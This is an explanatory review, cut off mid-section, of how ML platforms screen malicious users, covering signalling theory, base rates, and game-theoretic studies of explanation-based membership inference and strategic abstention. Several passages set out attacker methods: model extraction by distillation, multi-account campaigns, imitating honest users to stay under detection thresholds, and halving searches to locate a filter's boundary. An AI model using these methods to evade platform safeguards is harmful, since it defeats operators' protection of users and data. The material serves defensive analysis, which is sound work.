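# How machine learning platforms screen honest users from malicious ones

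## The problem of serving users whose intentions are hidden

Companies often offer their machine learning models to the public as a service. Users send queries, such as a question to a chatbot, an image for a classifier or a task for a coding agent. The operator sets the rules of access and sees the text, number and timing of each user's queries, as well as their payment card and internet address, but it does not see why they are asking. A hospital's security staff and someone planning to attack the hospital may use the same words to ask how a piece of ransomware spreads.

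An honest user has a purpose that the platform's operator (here called "the platform") would accept if it knew it, and a malicious user has one it would reject. Economists call this kind of hidden fact a person's type. A platform that refused everybody would be perfectly secure but useless, and one that answered everybody would serve malicious users as well as honest ones. The platform therefore has to consider both utility, the value honest users get from the service, and security, the harm from malicious users that the platform prevents. How much of one it must give up for the other depends on how well it can tell the two types apart or get users to sort themselves.

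### Aims, options and levels

Malicious users want different things. Some want the model itself, so they collect enough answers to reconstruct it or build a working copy, which researchers call model extraction. With language models, the usual method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers also distil their own models, so distillation counts as extraction only when it is done without permission. Some users want private data, such as names or medical details, that the model took in during training and may reproduce. Some look for inputs that the model misjudges, as a spammer does by trying different wordings until one gets past the filter. Others want answers that will help them do harm.

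These aims map fairly well onto *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025). For predictive models, NIST lists evasion (inputs built to fool the model), poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), and privacy attacks. For generative models it adds misuse. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) works through the defence of a fictional language-model provider and counts eight types of attack. Some have little to do with what the model knows: flooding the service with requests, using it with stolen credentials, and operating fleets of fake accounts.

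The platform can answer a query, abstain by returning no answer, or degrade the answer by making it vaguer or less precise. It can also delay the user, cap the number of queries, charge money or require computing work, ask the user to verify an identity or profession, or suspend the account. If it mistakenly applies one of these restrictions to an honest user, that user may lose a few seconds or may lose a tool that a business depends on.

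The platform also has to choose the level at which it acts, from a single prompt to a campaign spread over several accounts. In Lee's serving pipeline, filters check each prompt before it reaches the model and each answer afterwards, and a behavioural detector analyses whole sessions. Penalties apply to accounts: rate limits, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated programs), closer monitoring and suspension.

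| Level | What the platform can observe | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Wording of the prompt, content of the answer | Answer, abstain, degrade |
| Session | Timing, refusals so far, variety of the queries | Delay, limit the rate, set a CAPTCHA |
| Account | History over days, payment, earlier penalties | Charge, verify, monitor, suspend |
| Group of accounts | Shared devices and addresses, sign-ups close together | Block shared devices and addresses, suspend the group |

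A single query is weak evidence of a user's intentions. Lee points out that a prompt that trips the safety filter may come from a curious researcher, a typing mistake or an attacker's first step. A session provides better evidence because people pause irregularly between requests, while scripts hardly vary their timing. Averaging over an account's whole history would obscure such patterns, because the day the behaviour changed would be lost among months of ordinary use.

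The group level also matters, because someone with a dozen accounts can absorb the loss of one, while an honest user with a single account cannot. Lee knew of no public, labelled records of attacks, and so simulated them with parameters drawn from published estimates and professional judgement. In the simulation, a campaign to copy a model runs on about twelve accounts. If the platform suspends one, a capable operator spreads its work over the other eleven, which each do 9% more, and gives up once 70% of the accounts are gone. These are assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. Lee's design also leaves malicious users some time to discover the thresholds for penalties, because it applies penalties within a day at most but changes the thresholds weekly to quarterly.

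### Signalling, screening and the condition for separation

Economists developed much of the theory of hidden types by studying hiring and insurance. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be and must judge by observable attributes. Spence called attributes that the applicant cannot control, such as age, indices, and those that the applicant can acquire with time, effort or money, such as education, signals. Signalling is an action by someone who knows their own type that changes what the other side believes about it. Nearly everything a platform can observe about a user is a signal in this sense. Even an internet address, which looks like a fixed fact about a user, is a signal, because a malicious user can rent one in a permitted country.

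Spence's worked example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. A level *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2, and it doesn't increase anyone's output. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least *y\** and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker gets no education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, or *y\** > 1. A more productive worker gets the required education if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, or *y\** < 2. Any *y\** between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, but only because the same education costs one group twice as much as the other.

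The same reasoning gives the separation condition for a platform. A requirement separates users when meeting it costs an honest user less than access is worth to them, and costs a malicious user more than access is worth to them. With *c* for the cost, *V* for the value of access, and *h* and *m* for honest and malicious:

*c*ₕ < *V*ₕ and *c*ₘ > *V*ₘ

In Spence's example, both groups gain the same amount from the higher wage, so the signal only has to be more burdensome for one group than for the other. Users of a model may value access very differently, and the two inequalities together imply that *c*ₘ/*c*ₕ must exceed *V*ₘ/*V*ₕ. If a copied model is worth a hundred times as much to its thief as a subscription is to a student, the requirement must be more than a hundred times as burdensome for the thief. A flat fee fails because it costs both the same, so a fee high enough to deter the thief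 would drive the student away first. An identity check works better if a false identity is expensive to obtain and a true one takes almost no effort to show.

When the condition holds, the outcome is separating, meaning that the platform can tell the types apart by their behaviour. In a pooling outcome both types behave alike, so the platform learns nothing from watching them. Spence described a wasteful form of pooling in which everyone acquires the education because the employer would assume that anyone without it was unproductive. The employer still knows only the population's average productivity. Similarly, a CAPTCHA that both people and bots solve doesn't help the platform distinguish them. Pooling can also be temporary. Lee's copying accounts look like casual users for about their first ten days because they send ordinary traffic.

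Tightening a requirement that already works does not improve the sorting. In Spence's model, raising the required education level *y\** from 1.1 to 1.9 only makes productive workers get more education. Sometimes no requirement works. Spence noted that if education came only in amounts of one or three units, requiring one unit would distinguish nobody, and productive workers would not find three worthwhile.

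Some time after hiring, the employer in Spence's model finds out how productive the recruit is and corrects mistaken beliefs. Platforms mostly lack this feedback. In Lee's simulation, investigators eventually identify only 10% of copying sessions, with a median delay of about 90 days. Even in hiring, the correction can fail, because applicants driven away by the employer's beliefs leave no data that could prove those beliefs wrong. Honest users whom a platform turns away also leave no data that could reveal the mistake.

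In screening, the side that lacks information takes the initiative, setting terms that lead people of different types to reveal themselves by their choices or stay away. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied insurers who cannot tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones. If insurers offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low price, and the partial cover is thin enough, high-risk customers choose the full cover and low-risk customers choose the partial. The low-risk customers go without full insurance that they would gladly buy at odds fair to them. Nobody gains from this, because the high-risk customers are no better off than if the low-risk ones did not exist. Honest users of a platform suffer the same kind of loss when they put up with delays and checks.

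The analogy with insurance is imperfect because a platform has nothing it wants to sell to a malicious user, who can only stay away or imitate an honest one. An insurer will sell to a high-risk customer at a high enough price, so the right menu of policies gives that customer no reason to hide the risk.

Competition can also make screening unstable. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that when high-risk customers are few, or when separating them leaves low-risk customers much worse off, a rival insurer can win every customer by offering a single "pooling" contract to all. That contract is not stable either, so the market may have no equilibrium. Some forty years later, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko found that an equilibrium always exists if firms and customers can choose what to disclose, and that it includes pooling. This suggests that where malicious users are rare and checks are tiresome, a platform's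 honest users will tend to move to a competitor that does not check, at least while the harm falls on somebody else.

### Who moves first

*Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1990) distinguishes the two kinds of model by who moves first. In a screening model, the uninformed side moves first by offering a set of terms, and the informed choose the ones that suit them best. In a signalling model, the informed move first and have to guess how the other side will interpret their actions. Odd beliefs can then sustain odd outcomes. For example, if firms believe that anyone with more or less than eight years of education is worthless, everybody gets exactly eight. Similarly, a platform that treated every hidden internet address as proof of malice could lead its honest users to stop hiding theirs, and it would then never see an honest user with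 a hidden address.

To keep deterring misuse, a platform must be bound to its inspection rule, not just announce it early. Suppose the threat of inspections keeps malicious users away. The inspections now cost money and find nothing, so a platform free to change its mind would stop them, and misuse would become worthwhile again.

Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game. In the security version, a defender commits to a policy for allocating limited inspections, and an attacker observes it before choosing where to strike. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) apply such games to AI oversight, including audits of the human feedback used to train models. They concede that real attackers seldom see the whole policy, but defend the assumption as cautious because a policy that holds up when attackers know part of it should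 also hold up in milder conditions.

Keeping a screening rule secret offers weak protection. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a defender can efficiently learn a rule for telling good inputs from bad, an attacker who observes enough of its decisions can efficiently learn the same rule. If the defender switches at random between two rules, the attacker's error equals the share of inputs on which the rules disagree multiplied by the probability of the less used rule. This error is usually small when both rules are accurate, because they rarely disagree much. In the paper's experiments with spam filters, the advantage of randomising faded as the defender trained on more data, because the two filters became more similar. The best policy tended to be choosing between the filters with equal probability against targeted attacks,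 and always using the more accurate one against indiscriminate attacks.

Honest people also adapt to rules. Vorobeychik (2023) observes in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that a malware author who alters code to pass a filter and a student who pays for test preparation to pass an admissions rule face essentially the same mathematical problem of changing the input enough to flip the decision, within a budget. A researcher who rewords a question to avoid a refusal faces it too, so evasive wording alone does not show that a user is malicious. A malicious user who imitates honest ones and deals with the platform repeatedly can also earn a good record first and misuse it later.

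### What one flag is worth

When no requirement separates honest users from malicious ones, the platform has to judge users by their behaviour. Suppose it has 1,000,000 users, 100 of them malicious, and a detector that flags 99% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones. It flags 99 malicious users and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. The posterior is the platform's probability that a user is malicious given their behaviour, and for a flagged user it is 99/(99 + 9,999), or about 1%. The other flagged users are false positives, honest users whom the platform would treat as malicious.

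*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same point about monitoring computer networks. It assumes a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion appearing in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Raising the detection rate does little to increase the share of alarms that are genuine. In the example of the million users, catching all 100 malicious users instead of 99 raises that share from 0.98% to 0.99%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises it to about 9%.

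The share of flags that are correct therefore depends on how rare malicious users are, and platforms have little reason to publish that. Lee assumes that between 0.01% and 5% of transactions are malicious and adopts the low end as a conservative figure, but 3.22% of sessions in the simulated test data are malicious. On that data, Lee's detector finds 99.3% of malicious sessions at a 1% false positive rate, and 77% of its flags are correct. The detector in the example is almost identical, but only 1% of its flags are correct because the base rate is lower. A real safety team would have only delayed and faulty labels, and would therefore measure the precision of Lee's detector at the same false positive rate as 36% rather than 77%.

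### When to act on a flag

Whether a posterior of 1% is reason enough to act depends on the action. Let *B* be the loss to an honest user if the platform acts, *H* the harm it prevents if the user is malicious, and *p* the posterior. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*B* on average and prevents *pH*. The platform should act if *pH* is the larger, which rearranges to

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

This is a case of the general principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that the best classification is the one with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities.

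Suppose *H* is 1,000. If refusing one query harms an honest user by 1, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and a flagged user with a 1% chance of being malicious is well above it. If suspension harms an honest user by 200, the threshold is 200/1,200, or about 17%, and the same flagged user is far below it. Across all 10,098 flagged users, either action prevents harm of 99,000, but refusing one query from each harms the honest users by a total of 9,999, while suspending them all harms the honest users by 1,999,800.

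The formula's weak point is *H*, the harm that a refusal prevents. A user who is refused can rephrase the request and try again, so one refusal seldom prevents the whole harm. If *H* is 10 instead of 1,000, the threshold for refusing rises to about 9%, and a single flag is no longer enough to justify a refusal. Before it can use the formula, the platform must also decide how much each party's losses count, so that *B* and *H* are on one scale.

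The platform in the example could suspend users on one flag only if its false positive rate were below about 0.05%. Otherwise it needs more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes this approach for computer networks. It proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. A malicious user keeps the service while the platform waits, but in the best case, when the detector's errors are independent, evidence accumulates quickly. If the detector runs three times, about 97 of the 100 malicious users and one honest user in the million receive three flags, so the posterior is about 99%. It is already nearly 50% after two flags, which is enough for suspension under the rule.

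In practice, flags on the same account are seldom independent, because whatever caused the first false alarm is usually still there the next day. Lee compares an account that is copying a model with an honest power user. The copying account runs about four sessions a day with 33 requests in each, the power user runs about five with 25 in each, and their safety scores are almost equal. Their timing differs more, with pauses that vary by about 8 seconds for the copying account and about 45 for the power user. An honest user like this works the same way from day to day, so a detector that relies on volume repeats its mistake. Lee's simulation also makes errors in human verdicts persist, drawing an error once for each account and applying it to all of that account's sessions.

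At the extreme, the same 9,999 honest users collect all three flags, and the posterior stays at about 1%. In a milder case, an honest user with one flag has an even chance of another at each later run. About 2,500 honest users then have three flags, alongside the 97 malicious ones, and the posterior is just under 4%, far below the 17% required for suspension. Further flags help most when they use evidence that the earlier ones did not. For example, sharing a device with a dozen suspended accounts is better evidence against a heavy user than another day of heavy use.

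## A game between a platform and a user who imitates honest users

A detector that catches 99% of malicious users today may catch far fewer next month, because malicious users can learn which queries raise suspicion and send fewer of them. Imitating honest users in this way helps them avoid being blocked, but it also keeps them from getting much of what they want from the platform.

### How a threshold restrains a user it never catches

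Suppose 20% of a platform's users are malicious. Honest users send a suspicious-looking query 10% of the time. The platform blocks anyone whose posterior exceeds 50%, which is the break-even point if blocking an honest user does as much harm as blocking a malicious one prevents. If malicious users send suspicious queries at a rate *q*, Bayes' rule gives the posterior after one such query:

0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8 × 0.1)

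Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are malicious and each user sends one query. If *q* is 60%, 120 malicious users and 80 honest ones send a suspicious query, so the posterior is 60% and the platform blocks all 200 senders. If malicious users reduce *q* to 40%, the highest rate at which they avoid being blocked, each group sends 80 suspicious queries, the posterior is 50%, and the platform blocks nobody. The platform still can't tell who is malicious, but malicious users send a third fewer suspicious queries and no honest user loses access. The platform gets this result only if it really would block users when the posterior is 60%.

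The limit tightens as the user sends more queries. Each suspicious query multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by *q*/0.1, and each ordinary query multiplies them by (1 − *q*)/0.9. When *q* is 40%, the posterior reaches 54% after five queries, two of them suspicious. When *q* is 20%, it is 49% after 30 queries, six of them suspicious. When *q* is 11%, it takes about 2,600 queries to reach 50%, of which 286 are suspicious, only 26 more than an honest user would have sent. A patient malicious user can therefore get a lot from the platform in total, but hardly faster than an honest user would. The calculation assumes that the platform knows *q*. If it guesses wrongly, the user can send more suspicious queries before being detected.

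### Why explanations reveal what a model was trained on

*A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2022) studies imitation on a platform that returns a label and an explanation for each query. Their 2024 paper, *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks*, extends the game-theoretic model. Its malicious user wants to learn whether a particular record was used to train the platform's model, which is called membership inference. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on its diabetic patients, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has diabetes.

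Each explanation is a list of numbers that measure how strongly each feature of the input influenced the label. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that the spread of these numbers can reveal whether a record was in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary, where the model's label changes, away from the training records. The model is confident around such a record, and a small change to the input barely affects its output, so every influence is close to zero. The influences are large and uneven near the boundary, where a small change affects the output much more.

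Shokri and colleagues measure the spread by the variance, the sum of the squared differences from the mean. They guess that a record was in the training data if its variance is below a threshold. Influences of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 have a variance of 0.02, while influences of 2, −1 and −1 have a variance of 6. With a threshold of 1, they would guess that only the record with the small influences was in the training data.

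The attack worked on shopping and hospital records with hundreds or thousands of yes/no features, where the models had largely memorised their training data. The shopping model, for instance, classified all of its training records correctly but only 75% of new ones. The attack failed on images, where explanations vary widely from one picture to the next, and on census data with few features, where the model had memorised little.

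The hard part is finding the threshold. An outsider can train "shadow" models on similar data and use the threshold that works on those models. With three shadow models, Shokri and colleagues did nearly as well as if they had known the best threshold. Kumari and colleagues consider a user without shadow models who tries to find the threshold by querying the platform repeatedly.

### The players and their payoffs

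At the start of the game, the user is randomly assigned to be honest or malicious, and only the user knows which. The platform starts with a belief *π* that the user is honest, equal to one minus the posterior probability that the user is malicious. It adds noise to every explanation, and adds more when it trusts the user less. It also decides at every moment whether to block the user.

A malicious user sees the variance of the explanations received so far and decides at every moment whether to keep querying like an honest user or to stop and attack. The platform also sees the history of variances and whether the user has stopped. Attacking is the user's last move because it reveals the user's type whether or not it succeeds.

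Most of the payoffs are proportional to *X*, the variance of the current explanation, which stands for the amount of information in it.

| Situation | Malicious user | Honest user | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps querying | *PX* | *PX* | *rₑX* |
| User attacks successfully | (*M* + *d′*)*X* − *d* | Never attacks | −*d′* |
| Platform blocks the user | −*k* | *PX* | *kX* if the user is malicious, *rₑX* if honest |

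*P* is the value of an explanation to any user who behaves honestly, *M* is the value of the information a malicious user gets, *d′* is the added benefit of a successful attack, and *d* is what a malicious user loses by dropping the imitation. The platform gains *rₑ* from serving a user and a larger amount, *k*, from blocking a malicious one.

While imitating, a malicious user earns exactly what an honest user earns and has to wait for the prize. Both players discount future payoffs at a rate *r*, which Kumari and colleagues assume is higher than the average growth rate of *X*. The longer the imitation lasts, the less the prize is worth today, so waiting hurts the malicious user even if the platform never becomes suspicious.

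The payoffs have a serious flaw in that they don't penalize false positives. An honest user earns *PX* both before and after a block, and the platform earns *rₑX* either way. The model is therefore useful for studying how a malicious user responds to the threat of a block, but not for deciding how strict the platform should be.

The 2022 version makes the stronger assumption that honest users never send suspicious queries. In practice, they often have good reason to ask about cases near the decision boundary. Someone who narrowly missed qualifying for a loan needs an explanation more than someone who was nowhere near qualifying. Explanations for near misses also have higher variance, so this applicant would be the first to receive noisy explanations or be blocked. In the 2024 version, an honest user may send the same queries as a malicious one, but the payoffs are unchanged.

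### Variance as a random process

Kumari and colleagues assume that *X* follows a geometric Brownian motion, a process that economists often use to model share prices:

d*X* = *μX* d*t* + *σX* d*W*

Over each short interval, *X* grows by an average percentage *μ*, and a random shock d*W*, scaled by the volatility *σ*, pushes it up or down. *X* stays positive, as a variance should, and each value builds on the one before. Kumari and colleagues expect a malicious user's queries to produce a path like this, rising with random setbacks, because the user chooses each query based on earlier answers. They use continuous time because either player may stop at any moment.

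The process also lets them borrow the mathematics of optimal stopping, which economists developed to decide when to make an investment that cannot be undone. It gives a formula for the variance at which the platform should block:

*X\** = [*β*/(*β* − 1)] × *c*(*r* − *μ*)/(*k* − *rₑ*)

Here *c* is the cost of detection and *β* is a number above 1 that falls as volatility rises. The platform should block sooner if it gains much more from blocking a malicious user than from serving one. It should wait longer if *c* is high, and also if *X* is volatile, because a high *X* may soon fall again.

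However, a share price is a questionable model for *X*, which the user controls. A user who asks about a record near the decision boundary can next ask about one far from it, which makes *X* drop immediately. Kumari and colleagues assume that the best sequence of queries would produce their process, but they do not construct such a sequence.

The model also leaves out users who repeat a query and average the answers to reduce the noise. If the platform draws fresh noise for each answer, averaging 100 answers removes nine tenths of it. The platform could prevent this by storing its first answer and repeating it.

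### The equilibrium

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each player's choice depends only on the current state of the game, here *X* and *π*, and neither player could do better in any state by choosing differently. The platform's belief must also follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In the equilibrium that Kumari and colleagues describe, the platform blocks the user as soon as *X* reaches a cut-off, *U*(*π*). A malicious user imitates honest ones while *X* is below a second cut-off, *L*(*π*), and randomises between continuing and attacking when *X* is above it.

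*L* rises with the platform's trust, so a trusted malicious user waits for a higher variance. *U* stays level or falls, so the platform blocks a trusted user at the same variance as a suspect one, or at a lower one. A possible justification for this counterintuitive result is that a trusted user's explanations contain little noise, so each one reveals more.

Kumari and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium of this kind exists under three main conditions. First, imitation must have some value to the malicious user (*P* > 0). Second, the payoff from stopping to attack must rise with *X*. Third, the user's cut-off curves for when the platform adds the least noise and when it adds the most must meet exactly once before the platform blocks the user. The condition for a single meeting point is a long inequality that contains the curves themselves, so one can check it only after solving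 most of the game.

The proof that the curves meet also has a weak step, because it lets the ratio of the upper curve to the lower one fall to zero when that ratio cannot be less than one. It is still plausible that the user has a cut-off for attacking and the platform has one for blocking, but the theorem is a weaker guarantee than it seems.

The formula for updating the platform's belief also contains an error. Let *R* be the probability that a malicious user would have kept querying, and assume that an honest user always would. Bayes' rule then gives a new belief of *π*/(*π* + (1 − *π*)*R*), but both versions of the paper print 1/(1 + (1 − *π*)*R*), with 1 in place of the prior *π*.

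If *R* is 1, malicious and honest users behave identically, so the platform's belief that a user is honest should stay at 20% if it starts there. The printed formula instead raises it to 56%, then to 69%, and eventually to near certainty. The formula can never give a belief below 50% while the user keeps querying. Because the platform adds less noise for users it trusts, using this formula would soon lead it to give clear explanations to anyone who kept querying.

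### What the simulations measured

The 2022 simulations used an image classifier, 500 pictures of flowers and four explanation methods. The platform blocked the malicious user in time with three of the methods and failed with the fourth, Gradient\*Input, which multiplies each feature's value by the model's sensitivity to it. But Kumari and colleagues chose different payoffs for each method. For Gradient\*Input, they set the benefit of a successful attack at 30 and the cost of dropping the imitation at 4.62. For the other methods, the benefit was between 7.6 and 20 and the cost between 13 and 35. The malicious user may have succeeded because the attack was more profitable, so the result doesn't show that Gradient\*Input is less safe.

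The 2024 simulations covered five datasets: shopping records (Purchase), hospital records (Texas), census data (Adult) and two sets of small images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Kumari and colleagues again used four explanation methods, with Gradient\*Input as the baseline. The other three were integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, which also trace a prediction back through the network to the input features. They estimated *μ* and *σ* from the explanations of test records, then generated 100 stages of the random process without simulating a user's choice of queries. They then counted the training records whose variance was below the resulting threshold.

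With Gradient\*Input, the threshold correctly identified more than half of the training records in every dataset except CIFAR-10, where the explanations fluctuated so much that no equilibrium existed. With each of the other three methods, it identified all the training records in Purchase and Texas but fewer than half in CIFAR-10. Of those three, only layer-wise relevance propagation allowed it to identify more than half in Adult.

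These figures include only records that really were in the training data, so a user who guessed that every record was a member would also score 100%. Shokri and colleagues tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would score 50%, and their attack did no better on Adult. This suggests that the better results for Adult in the 2024 simulations are due to how Kumari and colleagues measured success.

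A more informative measure is the share of members that an attack finds while wrongly naming very few non-members. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, recommends reporting this share at a false positive rate of 1% or lower. One of the strongest attacks it covers finds only 2.2–3.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but those members face a real privacy risk.

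Several other factors changed the results in the 2024 simulations:

- **Number of features.** On artificial data with two classes and a five-layer network, the threshold identified more than half of the members when there were 1,000 features, but fewer than half with 100 or 6,000. With ten features, the simulated variances collapsed to zero.
- **Size of the model.** A network with two small hidden layers could not learn to distinguish 100 classes. The platform's belief that the user was honest stayed at 100%, so it added no noise at all.
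- **Length of training.** More rounds of training raised the malicious user's success on Adult, made no difference on Texas and lowered it on Purchase. Shokri and colleagues, by contrast, found that their attack improved as training continued and the model memorised more.

The effect of the number of features is the most credible of these results, because Shokri and colleagues also found that variance was most revealing on artificial data with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 features. The other results may depend on the simulated process as much as on the models.

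### One user, known payoffs and a single source of information

The game has one user with one account. A malicious user with several accounts can start over with each one, because every new account begins at the platform's prior regardless of the evidence against the old ones. In the worked example, an account that has reached a posterior of 50% has no suspicious queries left, but its owner can open another at 20%. Having to imitate honest users restricts a malicious user much less when accounts are easy to get, unless the platform can link them.

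The players are also assumed to know each other's payoffs. The platform's cut-off depends on the malicious user's cut-off, which depends on how much an attack is worth to that user. A platform can estimate its own cost of detection, but it has little idea what a stranger would pay to know whether someone's record was in a hospital's data. If it underestimates that value, it will expect the attack at the wrong time.

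Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks in which a malicious user works out explanations from the model's ordinary predictions, so a platform that adds noise to its explanations, or stops providing them, may still reveal whether a record was in the training data. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) describes an attack that compares how likely a record's variance would be if the record had been in the training data and if it had not, rather than using one threshold for all records. An attack that uses the best single threshold, which the malicious user tries to find in Kumari's game, may therefore not be the best attack available.

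The platform may not need to guess the user's type. *DeepLeak* (Oksuz et al., 2026) tested protective changes to explanations across 15 explanation methods and reported that they reduced leakage by 46.5–95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. If such changes work for everyone, the platform avoids the risk of giving an honest user a bad explanation because of a mistaken belief about their type. The changes are less attractive where honest users need very detailed explanations, because higher-quality explanations also tend to leak more (*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

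### A chatbot that asks before it refuses

*Balancing Safety and Information Disclosure in Medical Chatbots* (Bimaj, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Padua, applies a signalling game to a chatbot that answers medical questions. The chatbot can answer, refuse, or ask the user to clarify the request. Its threshold for refusing rather than answering is the one from the previous section, written here as *r*/(*r* + *k*), where *r* is the value of helping an honest user and *k* is the damage from helping a malicious one. Unlike Kumari and colleagues, Bimaj counts refusing an honest user as a loss.

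Bimaj sets *r* at 2 and *k* at 1, which gives a threshold of about 67%. When the chatbot can ask for clarification, it answers below 39%, asks between 39% and 79%, and refuses above 79%. These limits depend on payoffs that Bimaj chose by hand, and the formula for clarification appears to swap two of them. In the formula, the chatbot receives the gain from stopping an attack when the user is honest, and the gain from helping an honest user when the user is malicious. Swapping the payoffs back would make asking worthwhile from about 28%.

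Clarification helps only if honest and malicious users answer differently. A malicious user can claim to be a nurse as easily as an honest user can. It helps more to ask about details that a nurse would know but an outsider would have to look up, though less so if the outsider can ask another chatbot. Bimaj also simulates a malicious user who becomes more cautious with each request for clarification. That user's queries look less and less suspicious, although the user's purpose has not changed.

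## Choosing which queries to leave unanswered

Bimaj's chatbot decides whether to answer by estimating who is asking. A platform can also fix in advance which queries it will leave unanswered, regardless of who sends them. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies this choice for a classifier that accepts or rejects each input, such as a bank's fraud filter. The platform may leave a fixed share of queries unanswered but must answer the rest truthfully.

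Two kinds of malicious user make the choice difficult. A gaming adversary knows where the decision boundary lies and wants a query close to it accepted. A learning adversary is trying to find the boundary, usually to copy the model. Leaving queries near the boundary unanswered stops the gaming adversary but can help the learning adversary.

### Users who already know the rule

The gaming adversary comes from strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their own data to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who find this out can buy books that nobody will read. In the formal game, one player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, may then alter the input, which reduces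 Contestant's payoff. Contestant gets 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, so it will accept a reduction of up to 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

Jury does best by demanding more than it wants. Suppose a school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and admission is worth the price of 50 books to a family. The school should require about 150, because a family with 99 would then have to buy 51, which would cost more than admission is worth. However, a family with 120 books, which already met the school's real standard, would have to buy 30 more.

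The right demand is easy to compute when each state has its own price, as with books. For more general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve.

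*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) lets the platform abstain. In its main example, users' true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, users above 0 are qualified, and users will raise their scores by up to 1 to be accepted. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 moves up to 0, and the platform wrongly accepts a quarter of all users. If it abstains on scores between −1 and 1, unqualified users would have to move by more than 1 to be accepted, so none of them try. Qualified users below 1 move up to 1 and are accepted, so the platform makes no mistakes and abstains only on the quarter it would have wrongly accepted. This policy is best if an abstention is less than half as bad for the platform as a mistake.

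However, the qualified users between 0 and 1 must now raise their scores to 1. Together they move exactly as far as the unqualified users did before, so the rule shifts the gaming to honest users without reducing it. Alkarmi and colleagues do not count this effort as a loss to the platform. Abstention can also increase gaming by unqualified users when gaming takes little effort. If users are willing to move their scores by more than about 2.8, unqualified users game more in total than they would without abstention, because many still find it worthwhile and must move further.

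A platform can instead keep users who would game its rule unsure of what the rule is. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi et al., 2024) shows that a platform sometimes classifies users most accurately when it publishes true but partial information about its rule. Suppose acceptance adds 1 to a user's payoff and imitating a qualified user subtracts 0.75. An unqualified user who knows the rule will imitate, but one who thinks two rules are equally likely, and that only one rewards imitation, will not, because the expected gain from acceptance is at most 0.5. The uncertainty lasts only until someone works out the rule from the platform's answers, which is the learning adversary's aim.

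### A fraud filter with a 30% budget

Gaikwad's worked example is a fraud filter that gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1 and accepts those below a threshold *b*. It may abstain on 30% of queries, sending them to review instead of answering them. Suppose the scores are spread evenly and *b* is 0.6. The filter could pick those queries at random, or it could pick all the ones scoring within 0.15 of the threshold, from 0.45 to 0.75, which also make up 30%.

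A fraudster who knows the threshold submits a transaction with a score of 0.59. Under the random rule, the filter accepts it 70% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the fraudster has a 97% chance of being accepted at least once in three attempts. Under the other rule, the filter never accepts it, and the fraudster has to keep the score below 0.45.

The second rule helps a learner who doesn't know the threshold, *b*. After one abstention, the learner knows that *b* is within 0.15 of the query. The learner can then search for the edge of the band, where acceptances turn into abstentions, by repeatedly halving the range. Starting at 0.5, the learner can use seven queries to place the edge between 0.445 and 0.453. Adding 0.15 gives a threshold between 0.595 and 0.603. A learner who doesn't know the width of the band can find both edges and take the midpoint.

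In this example, though, the random rule offers little more protection. Each label shows which side of *b* the query fell on, so the learner can halve the range using labels alone and repeat any query that goes unanswered. Getting seven labels takes ten queries on average. Gaikwad acknowledges this and says the difference appears only for some classifiers and query distributions.

The two rules also affect honest users differently. Random abstention inconveniences everyone equally, and a customer who tries again will probably get an answer, whereas abstaining near the threshold affects the same borderline customers every time, however often they try. But a real classifier makes most of its mistakes near its boundary, so these customers also gain most from a human review. Gaikwad's analysis treats a review, a request for documents and a delay as equivalent because none of them shows a learner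 a label, but an honest user would much prefer some of these to others.

### How many queries a learner needs

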